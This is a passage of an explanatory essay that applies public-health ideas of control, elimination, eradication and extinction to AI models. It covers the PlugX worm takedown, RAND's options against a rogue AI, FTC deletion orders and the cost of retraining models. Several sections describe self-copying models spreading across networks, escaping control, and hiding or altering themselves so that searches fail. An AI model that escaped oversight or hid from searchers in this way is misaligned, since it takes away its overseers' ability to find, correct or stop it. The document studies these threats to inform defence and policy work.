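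### Where should a site act first?

A site that bans a model can target the copies that people bring in from elsewhere or the copies that users make from those already on the site. The formula for imported malaria cases, R/(1 − R), compares the two. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that each month people upload 20 copies of a banned model to a site from elsewhere. Some users download a copy and upload it again, so each copy leads directly to 0.8 more on average before moderators remove it. The 20 imported copies then lead to 20 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 80, further copies.

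| Re-uploads from outside each month | Reproduction number | Further copies | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 80 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

Reducing the reproduction number from 0.8 to 0.5 or reducing the re-uploads from 20 to five would leave 20 further copies either way. Reducing the re-uploads leaves fewer copies in total, 25 instead of 40, because the re-uploads are copies too. But it requires preventing three-quarters of them, while the reproduction number has to fall by only three-eighths. If users copy a file at a steady rate for as long as it is online, moderators could reduce the reproduction number by that much by removing files after five days on average instead of eight.

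Lowering the reproduction number, R, has a greater advantage over reducing re-uploads when R is high to begin with. A small percentage cut in R reduces the further copies by 1/(1 − R) times that percentage. At an R of 0.8, cutting it by 1% removes about 5% of the further copies, whereas 1% fewer re-uploads removes only 1%. At an R of 0.2, the same cut in R removes about 1.25%, so the two measures have similar effects. A site whose users copy from one another should therefore start with faster removal, while one where nearly all copies come from outside has to deal with the source.

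The owner can tell which kind of site it is from the share of copies that were imported, just as a health ministry can from the share of measles cases that were imported. To do this, the owner would need records of who downloaded and uploaded what.

Hugging Face probably had the second kind of problem, since the volunteers were bringing in files they had saved from Civitai. Removing the batch-upload program, which was on Hugging Face, would have slowed them down. The site could also have compared each new file's hash with the hashes of the deleted models, which the Zurich researchers had on a spreadsheet. That would have blocked exact copies from any source, but uploaders could have learned to evade the check by changing a single weight.

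### The PlugX worm, country by country

Governments have tried to clear running copies of a program called PlugX from whole countries. PlugX is ordinary malicious software, not AI, and lets intruders control a computer remotely. A version from 2020, which researchers link to the Chinese hacking group Mustang Panda, copies itself onto flash drives. It checks for a drive to infect every 30 seconds, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. It infects another computer when someone plugs in the drive and clicks on a disguised shortcut.

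Computers infected with PlugX contact a server for orders, and by 2023 the hackers had abandoned one of these servers. Two researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over its internet address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that about 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries contacted it over six months, 90,000 to 100,000 of them on a given day. Anyone else with $7 could have taken over the address and used the infected computers for an attack.

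The researchers found two ways to remove the worm. A single reply from the server could make the worm delete itself from the computer, but the flash drive would stay infected. A set of six replies could also clean a drive that was plugged in at the time, but this meant rearranging files on the owner's drive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the operation mostly used the first method.

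Sekoia left the decision to national authorities because of the legal risks. Thirty-four countries asked for records of their infected networks, 22 were interested in removing the worm, and ten did so, under the supervision of Paris prosecutors and the French gendarmerie. The server sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address, perhaps because several computers shared an address or because some were reinfected from a drive.

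The FBI obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks before the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025 (U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*). The FBI counted at least 45,000 US IP addresses that had contacted the malware's server since September 2023 (Vumetric's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*, 2025).

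The two figures count different things, so they don't show that the FBI cleaned only 9% of infected American computers. The worm has no serial number, so investigators could count only internet addresses. One computer may use dozens of addresses in a year, and all the computers in an office may share one. The worldwide figures have the same problem. SecurityWeek gives an average of 20,000 new infections a day, or about 3.6 million over six months, which is well above the total of 2.5 million addresses. Many of the infections counted as new were probably old ones with a new address.

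The operation achieved control by the 1997 definitions. Infected flash drives remained in drawers across the United States, where they could start new infections, as a disease reservoir does. The Justice Department advised owners to use antivirus software and install updates to avoid reinfection. Aimé and Meslay call the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of the way it spreads.

PlugX was also an easier target than most AI models would be. Its copies kept connecting to one server, so investigators could detect them and send them a command to delete themselves. A model on a private computer can run without connecting to any server.

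### Do borders mean anything for software?

The best argument for using countries as areas is that legal authority stops at the border. An American court could allow the FBI to delete files from American computers, but French prosecutors could not have done so. Action by a small number of countries can also reach most infections. About 15 countries had more than 80% of the PlugX infections, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*. AI models also need chips, which are in buildings that a government can inspect.

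But a border does little to keep software out. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* describes a later variant of the worm that drew attention in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and by the following January was also in Ghana, 10,000 miles away. That variant spread on flash drives, which are much slower than a network. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the 54-gigabyte file of Qwen3.6-27B could be copied across a border in a little over seven minutes. If the connection was encrypted, officials could not tell the file from any other large download.

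The model may affect a country even if nobody imports a copy, because residents can use it on a server in a neighboring country and criminals abroad can use it against them. The country could block foreign services, but this would restrict use of the model rather than copies of it.

A cloud provider or hosting site has a firmer boundary than a country, and it can check what customers upload and close their accounts without a warrant. However, customers can leave. Those running a very large model may find few other places with enough computers, but those using a compressed Qwen file could run it on a home computer.

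The right area depends on whether the goal is to eliminate disease or infection. A country suits elimination of disease, because its government can count victims where they live and require local companies to fix their systems. A provider is a better choice for elimination of infection. National laws still help with this goal, because a law that applies to every provider in a country makes it harder for customers to switch to a more permissive one.

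### The laboratory-held, openly released and self-copying models

For a laboratory-held model, the developer can carry out all the measures itself. Control is well defined, and a system like OpenAI's makes it achievable. Elimination of infection is also achievable, since the developer can stop every job and check its own list to confirm that none is running. But the developer still has the model in storage, so elimination lasts only as long as its managers choose not to restart it. The goal fails without anyone noticing if a stolen copy is running elsewhere. Elimination of disease is a useful second defence, because fixing the flaws that a model could exploit also helps against a copy that has escaped.

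For an openly released model, the appropriate goal is control of harm, together with elimination of disease for harms whose targets somebody can protect. A single site or provider can reasonably aim for elimination of infection, but only for copies it can recognise. A country can also define that goal clearly if its government states which versions count, but the government could not confirm success without searching private computers. A government that announced elimination would probably have removed the copies held by large providers and left the rest, much as the FBI left the flash drives untouched.

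Elimination of infection, in the public-health sense, applies best to a model that copies itself. A provider or a country could aim to keep the model's reproduction number well below 1, so that chains of copying started by an imported copy die out. Fixing flaws in the targets would protect them and slow the copying. Measuring the reproduction number would be hardest, since the copies might not report to any server. People who wanted the model could also keep restarting it, and each copy they started would count as an importation even if it came from a disk inside the country.

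## Eradicating running copies of an AI model worldwide

A country or cloud provider that has cleared a model from its own computers has to keep watching for copies from elsewhere, which eradication would make unnecessary. The 1997 definition, adapted to AI, would count a model as eradicated when no unauthorised instance is running anywhere, none will ever run again, and nobody needs to take further measures to keep it that way.

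The word "unauthorised" makes this goal looser than its public-health counterpart. A developer could run 10,000 instances of its own model and still meet the goal, as long as nobody else ran any. An ordinary user's instance of an openly released model would count as unauthorised only if governments had banned the model.

Eradication is a well-defined goal once governments have settled who may run the model and which altered versions count as copies of it. Two inspectors who could see every computer in the world would then agree on whether an unauthorised copy was running. They could only predict that none would ever run again, but the commission that certified smallpox eradication also had to predict that the disease would not return.

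### An argument that eradication is impossible

The argument against the goal has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Stored weights survive a shutdown.
2. Anyone who holds them can start a new instance.
3. Zero running instances is therefore not permanent unless measures continue.
4. What a shutdown achieves is therefore worldwide elimination, not eradication.

The first premise describes normal practice, since stopping an instance leaves the model's file on the disk. A forum discussion, *brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had "deactivated, encrypted" a model after an incident. An encrypted file is useless to anyone without the key, but it still exists. The premise fails only if every copy of the file is destroyed, which would also make the model extinct.

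The second premise needs a qualification, because the holder also needs a computer that can run the model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but that a cluster of only a few can run it. Even that is beyond most households, though small models need much less. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a test in which researchers split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. It ran slowly, but the boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 in all.

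The third step doesn't follow strictly from the first two, since a stored file may never be loaded, but nobody could safely assume that all the holders would leave their files alone. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for responding to AI systems that have escaped human control, Gruetzemacher (2026) makes a similar point about emergency measures such as disconnecting networks, writing that lifting them before the threat is gone "essentially resets the clock". The only sure method Gruetzemacher identifies is to leave some or all of the measures in place indefinitely, which governments would be unlikely to do unless the damage had been close to existential.

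The fourth step uses "elimination" more broadly than usual. The word normally applies to a limited area, where the infection can return from elsewhere. When the area is the whole world, stored files create the same risk, because they don't count as running instances but can be used to start new ones.

### Why smallpox counts as eradicated

The same reasoning would mean that smallpox, Dowdle's own example of eradication, has not been eradicated. The virus survives in two laboratories, someone with access to it could infect a person, and the guards have to stay. Dowdle also made extinction a separate goal, so the survival of specimens cannot by itself rule out eradication.

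The third step of the argument is wrong because it treats all continuing measures alike. Two laboratories still guard stocks of the smallpox virus and some governments keep vaccine in reserve, but the rest of the world no longer vaccinates children or checks travellers for the disease. A model would be in a position similar to smallpox if only the holders of its weights had to take precautions, and everyone else could stop searching computers and checking uploads.

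That is possible for smallpox because the official stocks are few, known and guarded. A simple calculation shows how few they have to be. Suppose there are *n* holders, and each has a chance *q* of letting an unauthorised instance start in any given year, whether through theft, carelessness or choice. If the holders' risks are independent, the chance that no instance starts in 50 years is (1 − *q*)⁵⁰ⁿ. To keep the risk of a restart below 10%, that chance must be at least 0.9:

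(1 − *q*)⁵⁰ⁿ ≥ 0.9

By the same approximation as in the rule of three, this gives:

50*nq* ≤ 0.105, or *nq* ≤ 0.0021

| Number of holders | Highest yearly risk each may pose |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1 in 950 |
| 100 | About 1 in 47,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 4.7 million |
| 1 million | About 1 in 475 million |

Two well-run institutions might meet this standard, and perhaps a hundred could if they guarded the file as carefully as laboratories guard a dangerous virus. Ten thousand ordinary computer users could not, because many would have kept the file to run it. The calculation also requires knowing *n*, and the forgotten vials in Bethesda show that even an official list of two holders can be wrong.

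A 10% risk over 50 years is an arbitrary limit, and a single restart might not matter much. The 1978 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham did not stop the world certifying eradication a year later. An instance that doesn't copy itself would be easier to deal with than that outbreak, if someone noticed it. But nobody has had to decide whether a small escape after certification would undo eradication.

### Which models could meet the smallpox standard?

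A model held by a single company comes closest to being eradicable, because that company controls who can use the weights. The company has a stronger motive to run its model than a laboratory has to release smallpox, but the instances it ran would be authorised. The main danger is a copy missing from the list of known copies. Barnett points out that training leaves copies on many chips, and that someone may have taken the weights before monitoring began. If the list is complete, eradication is achievable in the same sense as for smallpox.

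An openly released model doesn't meet the standard, because nobody knows how many people have the file and many of them want to use it. If the model is small enough to run on computers that nobody monitors, Barnett thinks preventing its use could become "effectively impossible". The prospects are a little better if a developer has shared the weights with a limited group. Authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that no member had passed on a copy.

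What would remain after a clean-up of a self-copying model depends on where its weights came from. Every machine that runs such a model also stores at least part of it, so a clean-up would have to delete the file as well as stop the program, whereas health workers usually aim only to end the infection. If the model had escaped from a laboratory and the clean-up reached every machine, only the developer's guarded copies would remain, which is close to how the smallpox campaign ended. If the model had been openly released, everyone who had downloaded it before the outbreak would still have it. Zhou and Freeman note that a self-copying program could also download its weights from a public site instead of carrying them.

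It is also unclear who would be responsible for such a clean-up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that instances an organisation believes it has shut down could persist as a "shadow population", and that no one would have the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. WHO could at least ask every member government to search for smallpox, but no organisation has a comparable role for AI models.

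### Proposals for stopping a self-copying model worldwide

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. Barnett cites METR's work from that year on the abilities a model would need to survive without human help: acquiring computing power, copying its weights to new servers, and adapting when people try to shut it down.

Researchers have since tested parts of that scenario. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, an openly released Chinese model, reached all eight machines in a simulated network at Anthropic in four of five trials. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the programs had been instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are good reasons to doubt that the model could have spread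 as easily through real networks, but weaker reasons to put off planning, since the models are still improving.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed study of how to stop such a model worldwide. It considers only measures that could have worldwide reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. It assumes an extreme emergency, in which an AI system has spread or is about to spread around the world and is likely to cause a catastrophe. It cites METR's analysis as one of the scenarios in which copies use the internet to multiply and coordinate.

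| Option | Intended effect | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics and power supplies that the AI needs | Widespread loss of electricity and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies can no longer spread or coordinate | Disruption of finance, public safety, industry and other essential services |
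| Specialised AI tools | The tools use up the computing power the copies need, or find and remove the copies | Less direct damage, but the tools themselves could get out of control |

Vermeer estimates that one nuclear explosion produces a strong electromagnetic pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 explosions. The damage to computers would still be uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal siding and no windows would reduce it tenfold. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them. Vermeer concludes that this method may not be viable.

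Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but technically very difficult. Vermeer considers interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, and physically disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables. The United States would have the most influence over the address system, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But other computers keep copies of the address records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, and over 600 cables in use or planned, which is too many to disconnect by hand in the time available.

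Vermeer writes that even a successful attack on internet routing would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. Similarly, closing every border during an epidemic would stop the infection from travelling but would not cure the people who already had it. After the attack, governments would have to organise the removal of the remaining copies without the internet.

The third option includes two kinds of tool. "Digital vermin" would multiply and compete with the AI for computing power. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for copies and remove them, which makes it the closest of the three options to a true eradication programme. Vermeer argues that restricting such a tool enough to keep it under human control may make it too weak to win. However, it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could take over.

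Another reason for caution about such tools is that a countermeasure that copies itself could later need to be eradicated too, much as the oral polio vaccine can itself start outbreaks. Vermeer would ideally include an off switch in the digital vermin, but notes that the rogue AI might discover and exploit it.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may well not work against an AI that has spread worldwide. Specialised AI tools appear the most promising of the three options, but they are still highly speculative. Because the remedies are so poor, Vermeer considers preventing the crisis especially important. Vermeer also concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, which would make local and national responses possible and reduce the need for drastic action by one country.

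RAND has held exercises on a similar emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which participants played senior American officials and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Gruetzemacher proposes responses that increase with the danger. The mildest are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. More serious incidents would justify cutting off parts of networks or denying the AI computing power, and only the worst would justify shutting down electricity supplies. In this framework, an automatic cut-off that people can quickly reset may be enough if AI systems unintentionally cause harm by interacting. If a system is deliberately working against its controllers, each measure should stay in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

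Vermeer's study is less useful for a self-copying model that is a nuisance rather than a threat to civilisation, because nobody would set off nuclear weapons to remove one. Patching software and closing rented accounts might remove most of its copies, as the PlugX operation removed many copies of that worm, but that would be control rather than eradication.

Barnett is more pessimistic about a dangerous model that can survive on its own, and calls its release "almost impossible" to reverse. Even Vermeer's extreme measures might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting advanced AI development, and argues that governments should keep the ability to prevent such models from being trained. But *The Closing Window* accepts that some self-copying models might spread widely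 without being able to do large-scale harm.

In public-health terms, Anthropic's advice is a plan for control that doesn't rely on eradication. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), the company wants people to make computers harder to infect and to prepare for a world in which self-copying models "are here to stay".

### Could anyone show that no copy was running?

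A commission could most easily certify eradication for very large models. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, estimates that the largest models of late 2025 needed several terabytes of fast memory to serve users efficiently. That takes specialised machines, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. Barnett reports that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and suggests that inspectors could look for others by checking satellite images, power supplies and records of chip sales. Manufacturers could also build chips that work only if they report their location.

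Moving a large model may also leave signs. According to experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, sending hundreds of gigabytes across a company's monitored network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. A one-terabyte file, about the size of the largest openly released models, takes more than two hours to send at one gigabit per second.

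However, heavy electricity use shows only that a powerful computer is busy, not which model it is running. Barnett mentions a different approach, in which inspectors verify that chips run only approved models. They would then not have to recognise every altered version of the banned model. But this would work only if it covered every machine that could run the banned model, including those in military data centres, where governments may not let foreign inspectors in.

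The number of such machines grows as hardware gets cheaper. If a model needs a computer that costs $1 million today, and the price of the same capacity halves every two years, that computer will cost about $31,000 in ten years. Many more people will then be able to run the same weights, so inspectors who now need to watch only large data centres will eventually have to watch small businesses as well. A certificate that relied on hardware being too expensive for most people would no longer be valid.

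Better training methods cause a separate problem, because they help developers train new models that can do the same things as an existing one. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Existing models don't get any smaller as a result, but a smaller new model might do the same harm after the old one has been eradicated.

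If a model already runs on household devices, inspectors could only check a sample of them. Suppose five billion devices could run the model, and inspectors check three million at random and find no instance. By the rule of three, they could be 95% confident that the share of devices running it was below one in a million, which would still allow for up to 5,000 instances. In practice the sample would not be random, because people determined to run a banned model would be less likely to let an inspector in.

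With a contagious disease, waiting makes up for the limits of sampling. It would also help with a self-copying model that kept spreading, but not with a model that people start from stored files. A year without instances is little evidence that no one will load the file the next year. The waiting period for Guinea worm can be based on the longest possible delay before a case appears, but there is no limit on how long a file can be stored before someone loads it.

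### A copy that responds to the search

Pathogens also change under pressure, as malaria parasites have by becoming resistant to drugs, but they are not aware that anyone is looking for them. An AI agent might be able to work out that people were searching for it and deliberately change or hide itself.

The rule proposed earlier for fine-tuned descendants also covers a copy that has altered its own weights. The definition applies whether a person or the model made the change, though self-altered copies would give testers more versions to examine.

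Some AI agents could spread and change without copying any weights. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents that consist of a few text files and rely on a separate language model. Such an agent would need to copy only its files, and versions that were better at spreading could come to dominate. A programme against it would have to target the files, because an agent that lost access to one language model might be able to use another. The agent would also depend more on outside services than one that copies its own weights, and the owners of those services might be able to cut it off.

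Concealment affects the evidence. Suppose a commission thinks there is an even chance that one copy is still running somewhere, and that a search would find a copy that made no effort to hide 95% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy remains is:

(0.5 × 0.05)/(0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%

Now suppose the copy hides so well that the search would find it only 10% of the time. The same clear result leaves a much higher chance:

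(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

In the second case the commission has learned almost nothing. Ten clear searches would reduce the chance that a copy remains to about 26%, but only if each search had an independent 10% chance of finding it. A copy that escaped the first search might well escape the next nine in the same way. The commission also wouldn't know which calculation applied, because it could only test its search on copies it already knew about.

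Eradication is a coherent goal even when copies can be hidden. A hidden instance is either running or not, and inspectors who could see every computer would agree on which. Concealment makes eradication harder, because people cannot stop an instance they haven't found, and it could make success impossible to confirm. Without that confirmation, a commission could not responsibly tell governments to stop searching, even if the last running copy had already been stopped.

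## Destroying every copy of a model's weights

Stopping every running copy of a model leaves its stored files intact, and anyone who has a copy of them can start the model again. Under Dowdle's definition of extinction, adapted to AI, a model is extinct when its weights no longer exist on any disk, in any backup or in any computer's memory. An extinct model cannot be running anywhere, because running it requires a copy of the weights.

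The data and code used to produce a model's weights can survive after every copy of the weights is destroyed, and people can use them to train a similar model. Destroying the weights looks more final than destroying a vial of virus because a weights file is equivalent to both the specimen and its genome.

### What a developer would have to delete

For a laboratory-held model, extinction is well defined, and the developer can achieve it if it knows where all the copies are. They may include:

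- the finished weights, on the machines that run the model and those that store it
- checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training in case of a crash (a late one may be nearly as good as the finished model)
- backups, including disks kept in other buildings
- copies at cloud providers, which may make backups of their own
- compressed and fine-tuned versions, including those from abandoned experiments

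Deleting a file in the usual way often removes only the record of where it is on the disk. The data stay there until something overwrites them, so the developer has to overwrite the disk or destroy it.

If the developer encrypted every stored copy of the weights with the same key, destroying the key would make them all useless at once, even those in forgotten backups. The developer would then have to account only for copies of the key and any unencrypted copies of the weights. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which gives an insider a chance to make an unencrypted copy.

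Proving the deletion to anyone else is much harder, because no file a company could produce would show that it has no other copy. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem" and points out that a developer could extract weights from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would occasionally record a signed hash of the weights in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. An auditor could use the records to find machines that had held the weights but were missing from the developer's list. The records would not show whether somebody had copied the weights to an ordinary disk.

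The same work describes a training transcript, a complete record of a training run. An auditor can check the transcript by repeating parts of the run, which could confirm which model the developer trained. But anyone with the whole transcript and enough chips could repeat the run and get the same or nearly the same weights, so the auditor would have to destroy the transcript too.

Cryptography can prove how a company uses a model, but not what is on the company's disks. *ZK-APEX* (2025) presents a way to prove that a model's answers come from a version that has "unlearned" particular data, without revealing the weights. It does not cover physical deletion of the old weights, because secure deletion is hard and often requires trusted hardware.

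### How the US government has verified deletion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered several companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had misled Facebook users. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which had trained facial recognition software on faces from its photo app. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) lists later cases against Amazon Ring, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and Kurbo, a WeightWatchers app.

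The Everalbum order gave the company 90 days to destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric data. This rule depends only on how a model was developed, so it covers fine-tuned descendants however much the company has changed them. The FTC wanted to stop Everalbum benefiting from the data, so it made sense to include them all. A programme to remove a dangerous ability might reasonably spare descendants that have lost it.

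The FTC relied mainly on Everalbum's word that it had destroyed the models. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required a written statement confirming the destruction, sworn under penalty of perjury, and a sworn compliance report a year later. Everalbum had to keep records for the FTC to inspect and let officials interview any staff who agreed. The order did not require an outside auditor to search the company's computers. It also let Everalbum keep material it needed as evidence in a lawsuit, as long as it told the FTC.

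The threat of prosecution for perjury gives executives a good reason not to lie, but it doesn't help them find a checkpoint that everyone has forgotten. The smallpox vials in Bethesda went unreported without anyone lying about them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence behind a decision to stop an AI system. A deletion order that granted a similar right could let outsiders look for forgotten copies.

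The evidence of deletion was weaker in a 2026 case. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid had given about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, without the users' knowledge. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later, Clarifai assured the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted the models trained on them. By then, copies of the models could have been circulating for up to 12 years.

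Destroying its models did not end Everalbum's facial-recognition business. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* notes that the company kept selling the technology under the name Paravision. A legal commentary on LexBlog argues that a large company could collect new data and rebuild a deleted model within days or weeks.

A company ordered to delete a model it had openly released could destroy its own copies, but it would have no power over copies that other people had downloaded. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) says that nobody yet knew how the FTC would treat such a company.

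### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that the company Runway released openly. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that its training data included hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. They recommended removing an early version of the model from mainstream sites, so that people could find it only in "the darkest corners of the internet" (Fortune, 2023). This would be control rather than extinction, because it accepts that some copies will remain.

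The model disappeared from its original page on Hugging Face in late August 2024. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people had downloaded it from that page more than six million times in the previous month. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred questions to Runway, which didn't respond. Civitai still offered the model, along with hundreds of derivatives, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

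The withdrawal did not eliminate the model even from Hugging Face, the site where it happened. A community page there for the same model, last updated on 7 September 2024, shows 2.36 million downloads. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes another copy as a mirror of the "now deprecated" original that has no connection with Runway.

Download counts don't measure how many copies exist, since one automated program can download the same file thousands of times. If only one in 1,000 of the six million downloads left a lasting copy, there would be 6,000 copies. If the authorities had a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 400. For an even chance of extinction, their chance of missing each copy could be no higher than about one in 8,700.

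### What a clean search would leave

If the authorities did destroy every copy, they would struggle to confirm it. Suppose the world has ten billion devices, and inspectors check one million at random and find no copy of the weights. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than three devices in a million have one. Up to about 30,000 devices could therefore still have a copy.

The number rises if the inspectors fail to recognise some copies on the devices they check. A hash identifies exact copies, but not an encrypted copy or one with a single altered weight.

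| Devices checked | Copies that could remain if inspectors recognise all they see | Copies that could remain if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About 30,000 | About 300,000 |
| 100 million | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 billion | About 30 | About 300 |

These figures are probably too optimistic. The ten billion devices don't include memory sticks in drawers, and someone who expects an inspection can move the file to one of those. Waiting doesn't make a copy easier to find, because a file doesn't spread by itself. Checking another million devices a year later only doubles the sample.

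Extinction is still well defined for an openly released model. It means that no copy of the weights exists. But once many people have downloaded the weights, extinction is very unlikely, and no search could confirm that it had happened.

### Clearing up after a self-copying model

A self-copying model would leave its weights on machines whose owners never asked for them. Most of these owners would be glad to have the weights deleted, whereas people who deliberately download an openly released model may want to keep it. Deleting a self-copying model's weights could therefore be easier, if investigators could find them. Copies that had stopped running would be the hardest to find, because they would send no messages that a network monitor could detect.

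If the model had escaped from a laboratory, the developer should destroy its own copy last, because investigators might need to compare it with copies that had changed their own weights in order to recognise them. They could also use it to test their search tools. To recognise exact copies, they would need only a hash of the weights, which is safer to publish than a virus's genome because it cannot be used to rebuild the model.

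If the model had been openly released first, extinction would be as unlikely as for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Training the model again

Even after every copy of a model is destroyed, someone could train a replacement, and this can become cheap. The best-documented example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. The documentation for *nanochat*, a project on GitHub by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives instructions for training a model of about the same ability and includes a table of the fastest runs.

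| Date | Training time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The last training time comes from RepoPilot, an automated summary of the project, and its cost assumes the documentation's rate of $24 an hour for a machine with eight chips. The $48 run would cost about $15 on spare capacity that a provider can withdraw at any moment. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years by January, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Some of the later gains came from AI agents. Latent Space reports that agents tried about 700 changes to the training program without supervision and found around 20 that helped, which reduced the time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

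These runs produced new models that scored at least as well as GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests, but they didn't recreate GPT-2's weights. If GPT-2 were extinct, training one of these models would not bring it back, though someone who wanted only its abilities might not care.

GPT-2 is weak evidence about today's leading models. It was a very limited model, and Karpathy likens talking to the $48 version to talking to "a kindergartener". An earlier version of the instructions on GitHub warned that $100 would not buy a high-performing chatbot and that large models were known for costing millions. GPT-2 is also the target of a public speed contest, so people have spent years making it cheaper to train. Its methods are public, while the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. The prices cover only the rented chips for a successful run, not salaries or failed attempts.

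Newer evidence comes from somewhat better models. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) estimates that about $4,400 of computing on consumer graphics cards is enough to match Qwen2-1.5B, which Alibaba released in 2024. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model that one person trained as an evening project, which scored 0.384 on the tests where GPT-2 scored 0.257. These models are still far smaller than the leading ones. But Qwen2-1.5B was only about two years old when Chen published, so a small model can become cheap to match much sooner than GPT-2 did.

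Destroying a model's weights therefore buys time, and a rough formula shows how much. Let *C* be the cost of training the model today, *B* the amount that a hostile group can spend, and *r* the factor by which the cost falls each year. The group can afford to train an equivalent after *t* years, when:

*C*/*r*ᵗ = *B*, so *t* = ln(*C*/*B*)/ln *r*

If the model costs $100 million to train and the group has $100,000, the cost must fall 1,000-fold before the group can afford it. If the cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, as GPT-2's did, that would take about seven and a half years. Barnett's estimates of progress in training methods, applied to cost, give a range from 1.7 years (a factor of 60 a year) to 6.3 years (a factor of 3). The group would also need the skill to train the model, and might have to wait for somebody to publish the methods.

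Imitation could be quicker, because a developer can train the imitation on saved answers from the original model. Deleting the original's weights prevents new answers but doesn't remove the saved ones. A popular chatbot leaves millions of these in its users' records, far more than a model that never left its laboratory.

### A file, a family and a capability

People who want a model to be extinct may have any of three targets in mind. The narrowest is a single file. Its extinction is easy to define, since inspectors can compare hashes, but may achieve very little. A developer could make the file extinct by changing one weight in a copy and deleting the original, and would still have a nearly identical model.

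A model family includes the original and the compressed and fine-tuned versions that count as the same model under the authorities' chosen rule. Destroying every copy of a family is the closest match to Dowdle's definition of extinction, because the extinction of variola would mean the loss of every strain. This is achievable for a family that has stayed inside one company, but it is not a realistic goal for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has hundreds of derivatives on one website alone.

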